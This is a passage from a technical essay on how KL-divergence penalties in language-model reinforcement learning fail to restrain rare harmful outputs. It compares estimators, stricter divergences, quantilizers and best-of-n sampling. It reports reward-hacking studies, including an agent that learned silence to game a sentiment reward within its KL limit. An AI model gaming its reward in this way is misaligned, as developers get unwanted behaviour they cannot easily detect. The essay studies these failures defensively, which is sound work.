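$k_1$ is the log-ratio, so its average is exactly the KL divergence. $k_3$ adds $w-1$ to the log-ratio. The average of $w-1$ under the trained model is zero because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)=1$, so $k_3$ also has the right average, and it is never negative. The average of $k_2$ is slightly wrong, but it is close to the KL divergence when the two models are close. For an output that has become 30 times as probable, $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are 3.4, 5.8 and 2.4. For one that has become a thirtieth as probable, they are −3.4, 5.8 and 25.6.

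An estimator with the right average can still push the model in the wrong direction, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show. Changing the weights changes the estimate for each output, and it also changes how often the model writes that output. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi]$$

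Developers either add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, or subtract it from the reward. In the loss, the software differentiates the formula and computes only the first part. In the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number and computes only the second. For $k_1$ the first part is zero on average, because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\ln\pi]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$ and the probabilities always add up to one. A $k_1$ penalty in the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the model, while a $k_1$ penalty in the reward gives the correct gradient.

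The table applies each choice to the two-group example with the same upward push of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta=0.1$. The training results come from Shah and colleagues, who trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math.

| Estimator and placement | What training minimizes on average | Drift ratio at balance (illustrative) | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | Reverse KL | 30 | Stable |
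| $k_1$ in loss | Nothing | No balance | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in loss | Reverse KL | 30 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 38 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in loss | Forward KL | 101 | Stable |

The collapse with $k_3$ in the reward makes sense given its gradient, which subtracts forward KL from the penalty and so rewards the model for making the reference model's outputs less likely. An output that has already fallen to a thirtieth of its reference probability receives a penalty of 25.6, which pushes it down further.

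The last row matters most in practice because group relative policy optimization (GRPO) popularized using $k_3$ in the loss. This widely used algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives the multiplier that this version applies to a sampled token as $1-\pi_0/\pi$. This multiplier stays below 1 however far the token's probability has risen, while the correct multiplier, the log-ratio, keeps growing. For the event in the example, the restoring force becomes $\beta(p-\varepsilon)$, so the forces balance when the event's probability has drifted a hundredfold.

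The difference is far larger when the reward is wrong. Return to the reward model that wrongly scores harmful answers 0.5 above ordinary ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the intended reverse KL leaves them at one in 6,700. Under forward KL, the main cost comes from the ordinary answers becoming less likely, so the optimum satisfies

$$0.5\approx\frac{0.1}{1-p}$$

and $p$ is about 80 percent. Training would have to sample the harmful answers often enough to discover their reward, so a short run might never get there. The calculation also applies exactly only when a single token decides between the two groups. Over longer answers, Tang and Munos point out, the token-by-token $k_3$ loss doesn't match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

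Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math and found little difference between using $k_3$ in the loss and using the correct gradient. They attribute this to the small overall KL, since the two directions of KL nearly agree when the models are close. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, where the KL starts out large, the $k_3$ loss made little progress. A small overall KL gives little reassurance about rare events, though, because they can become a hundred times more likely while the overall KL barely changes.

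Shah and colleagues also found that, at $\beta=0.05$, a Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored higher on ordinary benchmarks than the version with $k_3$ in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6 percent on math and 19 percent on college science questions.

Recent work still puts $k_1$ in the wrong place. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, adds the average log-ratio per token directly to the loss and reports that this effectively constrains drift. If the software differentiates that formula as written, on fresh rollouts, the penalty has no effect on average except a slight push toward longer answers, caused by dividing by length.

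A second problem with putting the estimate in the loss is that a penalty computed separately at each token ignores how early tokens affect which tokens the model samples later. In the running example, suppose training makes harmful continuations more likely after a compliant opening. A penalty on the whole answer would discourage the opening because of the continuations that follow it, but a token-level loss would not.

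Researchers disagree about whether the missing part helps. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores it and reports better results on math when the model gets 16 tries. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue that penalizing whole answers doesn't help when answers are long and rewards are reliable. On questions that required a search engine, their token-level version averaged 34.8 percent, while an existing method with a whole-answer penalty averaged 10.6 percent. Neither result is about rare harmful answers, where the later tokens may matter more.

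### Using the whole vocabulary

Some of the noise in these estimates is avoidable. At every position in a rollout, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but $k_1$ uses only the token that the model happened to write. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them. They compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and add up the results:

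$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The prompt and those tokens together form a prefix.

Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. It replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, which leaves the overall average unchanged. It cannot increase the variance, because a quantity's variance is the variance of these conditional averages plus the average variance around them, and the step removes the second part.

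Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive movie reviews, using 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the estimated KL was 6.76 nats, and its standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. (If 0.16 is the spread of the average over all 512 prompts, single rollouts had a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, close to the 3 assumed above.) The $k_3$ estimate did much worse, at 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because $w$ was enormous whenever the tuned model produced a type of negative review that it almost never wrote but the reference model often did.

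The full-vocabulary estimate helps with rare events, up to a point. In the running example, the model opens as if to comply once in 100,000 tries. Suppose the answer's first token decides this. Every rollout has a first token position, so the estimate always includes the compliant token there, even when the model doesn't write it. If that token's probability rises a hundredfold, to one in 1,000, it adds about 0.0046 nats to the estimate in every rollout.

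A sampled KL penalty can miss changes that come after the compliant opening. Suppose the opening stays at one in 100,000 but the share of openings that lead to harmful answers rises from one in ten to one in two. Harmful answers that follow this opening become five times as probable. The KL at the decisive position is large, about 0.5 nats, but only rollouts that begin with the compliant opening reach it. A batch of 10,000 rollouts has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, in which case the estimate omits that KL. Computing exact probabilities at every prefix in such a batch doesn't help, because the decisive prefix is not among them.

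The fading force also remains, because the full-vocabulary method makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The average pull on the compliant token still shrinks with the token's probability. The penalty applies a small, steady pull on every rollout instead of a large one on one rollout in 100,000. That should make training more stable, and Amini and colleagues found that it did. Among 36 models trained with different penalty strengths, the full-vocabulary method produced 76 percent of those with the best tradeoffs between reward and KL. But the average pull is the same size, so it balances an indirect push at about the same drift ratio.

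### What shortcuts leave out

Storing a probability for every token at every position takes a lot of memory, so Zhang and Ba compute the KL exactly for only the $k$ most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one token sampled outside that set. They prove that, with a small correction, both the estimate and its gradient are correct on average for any $k$.

The extra draw makes rare tokens more likely to be sampled. If, for example, the top tokens hold 99.9 percent of the probability, a token with probability one in 100,000 comes up in one in 100 draws from the remainder. The estimate then scales that token's contribution down by a factor of 1,000 to stay correct on average.

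Dropping the extra draw removes that token from the calculation. With $k=32$, Zhang and Ba found that a forward-KL version without the draw averaged 42.2 percent on seven question-answering benchmarks, against 42.3 percent with it. They keep the draw by default, but a developer looking only at those scores could reasonably leave it out. The penalty would then exert no direct restoring force on a compliant opening outside the top 32 tokens.

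Their correction also affects the tail. Without it, training on the reverse-KL version minimizes the KL plus the total probability of the top $k$ tokens, which moves probability toward all the others. Zhang and Ba found this useful for keeping the model's outputs varied, and adding it back on purpose raised the reverse-KL score from 36.4 to 42.5 percent. The size of the shift is easy to work out if no reward opposes it. Minimizing

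$$\sum_v\pi(v)\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}+1_{\text{top}}(v)\Big]$$

where $1_{\text{top}}$ is 1 for the top tokens and 0 for the rest, gives $\pi(v)\propto\pi_0(v)\,e^{-1_{\text{top}}(v)}$. If the top tokens hold nearly all the probability, every other token becomes about $e$, or 2.7, times as probable at that position. This holds for any $\beta$. Zhang and Ba also use a moving average of the trained model as the reference, so the increase could repeat as the reference catches up. They measured accuracy and the variety of outputs, not harmful answers, so the effect on real rare events is unknown.

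Truncated sampling can also keep the penalty from acting on rare outputs. Under nucleus sampling, for instance, the model picks only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 95 percent. If training rollouts come from a truncated distribution, a one-in-100,000 opening never appears, no matter how many rollouts the developer collects, so a sampled penalty never acts on it directly. This does no harm if the deployed model always uses the same truncation, since users won't see the opening either, but it is a problem if the deployed model samples from the full distribution. A full-vocabulary penalty avoids the problem at the first position if the code computes probabilities before truncation. It still doesn't act directly on what follows the opening, because the rollouts never get that far.

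### Which recipes still use the penalty

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ widely. Besides the GLM-4.5 and Olmo runs mentioned earlier, *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and math exams, describes training without the penalty or the reference model, because two models would not fit in the memory of the two available graphics processors.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps the standard arrangement, a sampled penalty toward a fixed reference. So does *RECIPE* (2026), a project on planning procedures from instructional videos, which sets $\beta$ to 0.04 and uses either the fine-tuned or the pretrained model as the reference. The main experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) use the same penalty strength for their GRPO comparison, but they penalize divergence from the model that wrote the current rollouts. Like the resets described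 earlier, this penalty does not limit total drift.

Researchers often keep the penalty to stabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing it made GRPO's errors increase during training when rewards were sparse. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues found that it could stabilize asynchronous training, in which the rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. A penalty tuned for stability only has to restrain common behavior, and a developer could choose a very small $\beta$ without noticing a problem.

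Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) proposes weakening the penalty on some tokens rather than dropping it. Vassoyan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to depart from its earlier behavior. Under the standard penalty, the probabilities of correct choices on these tokens often fell back to their initial levels. The model learned much better when the penalty was weakened wherever the reference model was uncertain.

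The result is good evidence that a KL penalty can hold tokens near their original probabilities when rollouts keep reaching them. It also suggests reweighting the penalty as a less drastic alternative to removing it. On a prompt that the reference model almost always refuses, the reference is confident about the first token, so the reweighted penalty would stay near full strength there. With a sampled estimate, though, the penalty would still act directly on the compliant token only when the model wrote it.

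## The case that even an exact KL limit is too loose

Suppose developers could compute the KL divergence exactly on every prompt, without sampling, and stopped training before it passed a fixed limit. A one-in-a-million event could still become thousands of times more probable, because KL is an average over everything the model writes, and the event would contribute little to that average even after such a rise.

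### How much KL a rare event needs

As before, $E$ has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference model and $p$ after training. The log-ratio of an output inside the event is the sum of a term for the event as a whole and a term for the output's share of it:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid E)}{\pi_0(y\mid E)}$$

Outputs outside the event split the same way. Averaging over everything the trained model writes gives

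$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}+p\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{in}}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{in}}$ compares the two models' relative odds inside the event, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{out}}$ compares them outside it. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms are the minimum KL for any model that gives the event probability $p$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which sorting outputs into groups never increases the divergence between two models. A model reaches this minimum if it keeps the base model's relative odds both inside and outside the event.

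| Probability after training (illustrative) | Least KL if the event starts at one in a million | Least KL if it starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 1.75 nats |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 nats | 9.7 nats |

Raising the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 100 requires a KL divergence of less than a tenth of a nat. The movie-review model that Amini and colleagues measured had a KL divergence of 6.76 nats from its reference model, which is enough to raise the probability of such an answer to 54 percent.

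A rarer starting point gives little extra protection, because the cost depends on the logarithm of $\varepsilon$. Rearranging the two-outcome formula shows that a limit of $D$ nats guarantees only

$$p\le\frac{D+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

A KL limit of one nat keeps an event's probability below about 12 percent if it starts at one in a million, and below about 8 percent if it starts at one in a billion.

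The training objective is looser still because it averages the KL over prompts. If one training prompt in a thousand can elicit the harmful answer, an average KL of 0.0062 nats is enough to raise its probability to 50% on that prompt.

Cohen and colleagues remark, in the passage quoted earlier, that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely. Given these numbers, that is right if "very unlikely" means "well short of common" and the limit is a small fraction of a nat. But their experiment used limits of 10 and 20 nats. A limit of 10 nats lets a one-in-a-million event rise to 76 percent, and 20 nats lets it become certain. Guaranteeing that the event stays below one in 100,000 would require a KL under 0.000014 nats on that prompt, and a model held that close to its reference could learn almost nothing.

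### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues next consider a reference model that is an ideal imitator of trusted people. Their agent's history is one long sequence of actions and observations. People chose the early actions, and the imitator predicts what those people would do next by weighing every computable hypothesis about them. A hypothesis that takes $n$ bits to write as a program starts with weight $2^{-n}$. Because the reward is imperfect, Cohen and colleagues treat near-maximal reward as a sign that the agent is doing something its designers would reject.

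Their main theorem shows that once something happens that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL limit. That limit depends only on the length of a few programs, not on how much human data the imitator learned from or how long the agent keeps acting.

The proof takes each hypothesis about the people and builds a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the new event occurs and then switches to maximizing reward. Writing down the switch takes some number of extra bits, $\Delta$, so the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Since the new event has never occurred, the two have always made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can separate them. The imitator must therefore give the switch a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent that always switches has a log-ratio of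 at most $\Delta\ln 2$ over its whole future. (They state the bound with a slightly larger constant.)

So the theorem describes another rare event that becomes certain at a modest KL. With $\Delta=20$, the switch has a probability of about one in a million under the imitator, and making it certain takes 13.9 nats. The theorem also gives a reason for a careful imitator to assign harmful behavior some probability even if the people it imitates would never do it. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet occurred. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

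How much this matters for real systems is uncertain. A program that searches for high-reward plans would be far longer than 20 bits. At 300 bits (a guess), the limit would be about 208 nats. That is a lot for one answer, but the limit covers the agent's lifetime, and an agent allowed two nats per answer would pass 208 after about a hundred answers. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it.

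Their experiment tests part of the argument on a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, played a student in a written conversation and also served as the reference. The trained agent played the teacher and earned more reward when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Instead of using a sampled penalty, they built the limit into the agent's architecture, so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed its budget. Errors in measuring KL therefore could not explain any failure.

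With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which count as neutral and earn half of the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. In both cases, most of the KL came from the first few empty turns. After those, the reference model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it added almost no KL. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

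A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior certain only if the reference model shows it at least once in about 22,000 conversations, since $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student saying things like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent ended up further from human behavior than from the reference model's imitation of it. The experiment was small, with three usable runs at each budget, and the bad behavior was rudeness. But it shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple, unintended pattern while staying within a strict KL limit.

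The experiment also shows why the total KL matters more than the KL per token. In a longer conversation with the same total budget, the average KL per token was lower, but the 10-nat agent stayed silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent stayed silent more often because more of the conversation came after the switch. Ten nats is 0.04 per token over 256 tokens and 0.01 over 1,000, so a developer who reports only the average could mistake a longer output for a safer one.

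They propose regularizing toward a different kind of imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the true description of the trusted person is in the set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Replacing the denominator of a log-ratio with something smaller can only increase the ratio, so

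$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{trusted person})$$

and a limit on the left-hand side also limits the right. Anything the person would never do gets probability zero.

Nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The agent would also have to stop and ask for help, though less and less often, and staying close to human behavior could keep it from far exceeding human ability. The proposal also doesn't change the two-outcome arithmetic. If the trusted person does something harmful once in a million times, an agent within 0.08 nats of that person can still do it once in a hundred times.

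### Rewards with heavy tails

A loose limit matters most when the reward favors something rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an extreme case in which errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function of its size. They prove that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

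Their construction picks a threshold $t$ and takes all the outputs whose reward exceeds it. It raises their total probability to $c/t$ for some constant $c$ and keeps the relative odds within each group the same. Since those outputs score at least $t$, they add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. If $\bar F(t)$ is their total probability under the reference model, the KL is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

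When the tail is heavy, $-\ln\bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL goes to zero as the threshold rises. In the example below, $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$.

| Threshold (illustrative) | Reference probability of exceeding it | Probability after training | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | At least 10 | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.15 nats |
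| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10 | 0.0003 nats |

From the first row to the last, the KL falls by a factor of more than 3,000 while the drift ratio rises from 100,000 to ten trillion. If the tail were exponential, with $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the same gain would take close to 10 nats at each of these thresholds. The model in the last row is no more useful than the reference model, because 99,999 of every 100,000 answers come from the reference distribution and the rest exploit an error. The formula for the penalized optimum also fails when the tail is heavy, because its normalizing constant $Z$ becomes infinite.

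Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They examined a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which has a light tail. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens did too. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens had a heavy tail.

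Because random samples rarely reach an extreme tail, they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's outputs averaged 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote it 1 percent of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise its average reward by only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that the extreme failure doesn't affect these two reward models. It is weaker evidence about a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, which 16,000 samples would probably miss. The paper also doesn't rule out that a stronger search would find higher scores.

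They also note that, even when the tail is heavy, the low-KL models in the proof are one family among many with high reward. With an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, in which case the model might become more useful too. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the KL or adjust the penalty to hit a target, and they note that a bounded reward prevents it. A reward that only marks math answers right or wrong is bounded, so this particular argument doesn't apply to it.

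"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that weakening the KL penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful if reward errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's real quality, and quality has no upper limit. But the paper questions whether real errors are unrelated to quality. It concludes that the KL term can't fully explain why training with imperfect rewards succeeds.

### Limits that hold for every event

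KL is loose because it averages the *logarithm* of the probability ratio. An output that has become a thousand times as probable has a log-ratio of only 6.9. Averaging the ratio itself is much stricter, and this is what the chi-squared divergence does. Write $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. Then

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, turns this into a limit on any event. Let $1_E$ equal 1 for outputs in $E$ and 0 for the rest:

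$$\pi(E)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[1_E\,w]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[1_E^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}=\sqrt{\varepsilon\,(1+\chi^2)}$$

With $\chi^2=1$, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most about one in 700. That is still a large rise, but the $\chi^2$ limit, unlike the KL limit, tightens quickly for rarer events. An event that starts at one in a billion can reach at most about one in 22,000.

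Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for this divergence in training on human preferences. They show that KL is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward learned from limited data, and they penalize the sum of KL and half of $\chi^2$ instead. At the optimum, each output satisfies

$$w+\ln w=\frac{r(y)-C}{\beta}$$

where the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The average of $w$ under the reference model is 1, so some output has $w\le 1$ and a left-hand side of at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, it follows that $C\ge-\beta$. For any output with $w\ge1$ the logarithm is not negative, so

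$$w\;\le\;1+\frac{R}{\beta}$$

The corresponding limit under KL alone is $e^{R/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ with rewards between 0 and 1, no output can become more than 11 times as probable, whereas KL alone allows a factor of about 22,000. In the earlier example, where the reward model wrongly scored harmful answers 1 and ordinary ones 0.5, the drift ratio at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 148 to about 4.5.

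The stricter penalty lowers reward because it limits rare correct answers as well as rare harmful ones. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10 percent of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model under the KL penalty solves it more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent under the mixed penalty (both figures are illustrative). Developers can lower $\beta$ to recover some of the reward, but this loosens the limit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five environments prone to reward hacking, including language-model training on human feedback. When each penalty was set to its best strength, chi-squared often gave the higher true reward, so the stricter penalty need not make a model worse overall.

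A chi-squared penalty estimated from rollouts has the same sampling problem as KL. Since $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $w$ over the trained model's outputs, an event missing from the rollouts adds nothing to the estimate. Suppose the running example's event has risen to 1 percent. The true $\chi^2$ is then about 100, nearly all of it from this event. A batch of 100 rollouts misses the event 37 percent of the time. In those batches, the estimate is close to zero if nothing else has changed.

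The mixed penalty has a stronger average restoring force than KL. In the earlier example with a constant upward push of $10^{-5}$ and $\beta=0.1$, it balances the push at a drift ratio of 9.4, compared with 30 for KL. But at a ratio of 9.4, the whole force comes from about one rollout in 106,000, unless training deliberately samples low-reward outputs.

KL and chi-squared both belong to a family called the Rényi divergences, whose members have an order $\alpha$. A generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, Hölder's inequality, gives one limit for all of them:

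$$\pi(E)\le\big(\varepsilon\,e^{D_\alpha}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

Order 2 is the chi-squared limit, because $D_2=\ln(1+\chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the KL case, the exponent goes to zero and the right-hand side to 1, so the inequality no longer limits anything. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a Rényi constraint to close the gap that Kwa and colleagues found. It proves that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the average reward bounded for a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones.

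At infinite order, the divergence is the largest log-ratio of any output. Limiting it to $K$ gives $\pi(E)\le e^{K}\varepsilon$ for every event $E$ with base-model probability $\varepsilon$. One version of *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for keeping models from reproducing copyrighted text, enforces such a limit during generation. At each token, it clips the model's probabilities so that none exceeds a fixed multiple of the probability under a safer model. These multiples multiply across tokens, so a factor of $e^{k}$ per token becomes $e^{Tk}$ over $T$ tokens.

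The clipping applies at every prefix the model reaches, however rare, so it avoids the sampling problem. But both models have to run for every token, and the limits are tight. If a 100-token answer may become at most 16 times as probable, and that limit is divided equally among its tokens, no token's probability can rise by more than 2.8 percent.

### Choosing among reference samples

Simpler methods leave the reference model unchanged and choose among its outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, ranked by reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, presents it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. An output in the top fraction has its probability divided by $q$, and the others drop to zero. (An output on the boundary gets whatever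 is left, which is never more than its probability divided by $q$.) Adding up over an event gives

$$\pi(E)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

The same argument covers harms of different sizes. If each output has a hidden, nonnegative cost, choosing from the top tenth can raise the average cost at most tenfold, no matter how badly the reward ranks the outputs. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee of this kind.

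Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the limits of that guarantee, which requires a ceiling on how far the reward can underestimate an answer's value. Without that ceiling, plain imitation has the best guarantee. Carey then trained quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed rewards. They did better than agents trained to maximize the reward in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one. These quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top-ranked demonstrations, so they only approximated the quantilization rule. An approximate quantilizer can exceed the $\varepsilon/q$ limit on the rare outputs that matter here.

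Best-of-$n$ sampling is a close relative that developers already use. The reference model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A harmful answer can win only if at least one of the $n$ is harmful, so

$$\pi(E)\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\le n\varepsilon$$

This holds for any reward, including one that always ranks harmful answers first. In the running example, best-of-16 keeps the probability of a harmful answer just under 16 in a million.

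Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL between best-of-$n$ and the reference model is at most

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact value. It can be far too high when the model has only a few possible answers, but it is nearly exact when every answer is improbable, which is the case for long texts. For $n=16$ it is 1.84 nats. The table compares best-of-16 with the worst that other constraints allow. For best-of-16, $\chi^2$ is at most $16^2/31-1$, or about 7.26.

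| Constraint (illustrative) | Highest possible probability of $E$ | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any model within 1.84 nats of KL | 0.165 | 165,000 |
| Any model with $\chi^2$ up to 7.26 | 0.0029 | 2,900 |
| Quantilizer with the top sixteenth | 0.000016 | 16 |
| Best-of-16 | Just under 0.000016 | Just under 16 |

The worst-case model in the first row can have the same KL as best-of-16 yet produce the harmful answer about 10,000 times as often, because it puts all its divergence into that one event while best-of-16 spreads its divergence over all the answers that score well. An evaluator who knows only that the KL is 1.84 nats can't tell which of the two they are evaluating.

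The strict limit reduces reward surprisingly little. Beirami and colleagues cite several comparisons in which, at a given KL, people or reward models preferred answers from best-of-$n$ at least as often as those from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The win rate of best-of-$n$ against the reference model is at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 94 percent for 16 samples.

The main drawback of best-of-16 is computation, since every answer requires 16 samples. A quantilizer that draws samples until one lands in the top fraction $q$ needs $1/q$ on average, which is also 16 for the top sixteenth. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, doubts that this is competitive, because the computation grows in proportion to $1/q$ and the selection pressure only with its logarithm. Sixteen samples give four bits of selection, and 20 bits would take about a million. The essay also argues that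 making the method more powerful makes it more dangerous, and the formulas support this. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, best-of-16 solves it at most 1.6 percent of the time, whereas reinforcement learning might eventually make the correct answer routine. A developer who wants new abilities from training will find a drift limit of 16 too strict.

Developers can avoid the repeated sampling by training a model to imitate the selected answers, but the trained model has no such guarantee. They can also reduce sampling by choosing among continuations block by block, which Beirami and colleagues say generally reaches similar tradeoffs with a tenth as many samples. The limit then multiplies with each block. With 16 candidates at each of five blocks, the factor is $16^5$, or just over a million, enough to make the running example's event certain. Taylor's quantilizers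 can fail in a similar way over a series of decisions, and MIRI lists repeated games among their known weaknesses.

### Whether anything pushes toward the worst case

The natural reply is that a limit describes what could happen, and training does not select for the worst model within it. Using all 1.84 nats to make one harmful event more probable would leave none for the changes that earn reward. Training would do that only if the reward favored harmful answers, or if indirect updates happened to make them more probable. As shown earlier, the exact optimum never raises the probability of an event whose outputs all score at or below average.

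This is a good objection to reading 0.165 as a forecast, and the evidence on rewards partly supports it. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of extreme rewards in the text that a chat model normally writes. But in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an ordinary sentiment reward favored an unlikely behavior that nobody wanted, and the agent found it.

For harmful answers to become a hundred times more likely at the KL optimum, the reward must wrongly score them $\beta\ln 100$ above ordinary ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, this error is 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$, which would be serious. At $\beta=0.001$, a strength that developers have used in math training, the error is 0.0046, and few learned rewards are that accurate on answers outside their training data.

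Indirect updates are harder to dismiss, because they can occur even when the reward has no errors. A hundredfold rise takes only 0.00036 nats, about a five-thousandth of the 1.84 nats in the comparison above, so a run could use nearly all of its KL limit on useful changes and still have room for that rise. The reply gives a reason to expect most runs to stay far from the worst case, but that reason depends on the reward and the direction of the indirect updates, because the KL limit does almost nothing to prevent the rise until the event is already common.

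Best-of-$n$ needs no such assumption. With the mistaken reward model from the earlier example, the KL optimum at $\beta=0.05$ makes the event 21,600 times as probable, while best-of-16 makes it 16 times as probable.

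## How much drift can a training run or test miss?

A developer who doesn't trust the measured KL can look for harmful outputs directly by having a judge read the rollouts. If the judge makes no mistakes and finds none, elementary statistics gives an upper limit on how common they could still be.

### When no harmful answer appears

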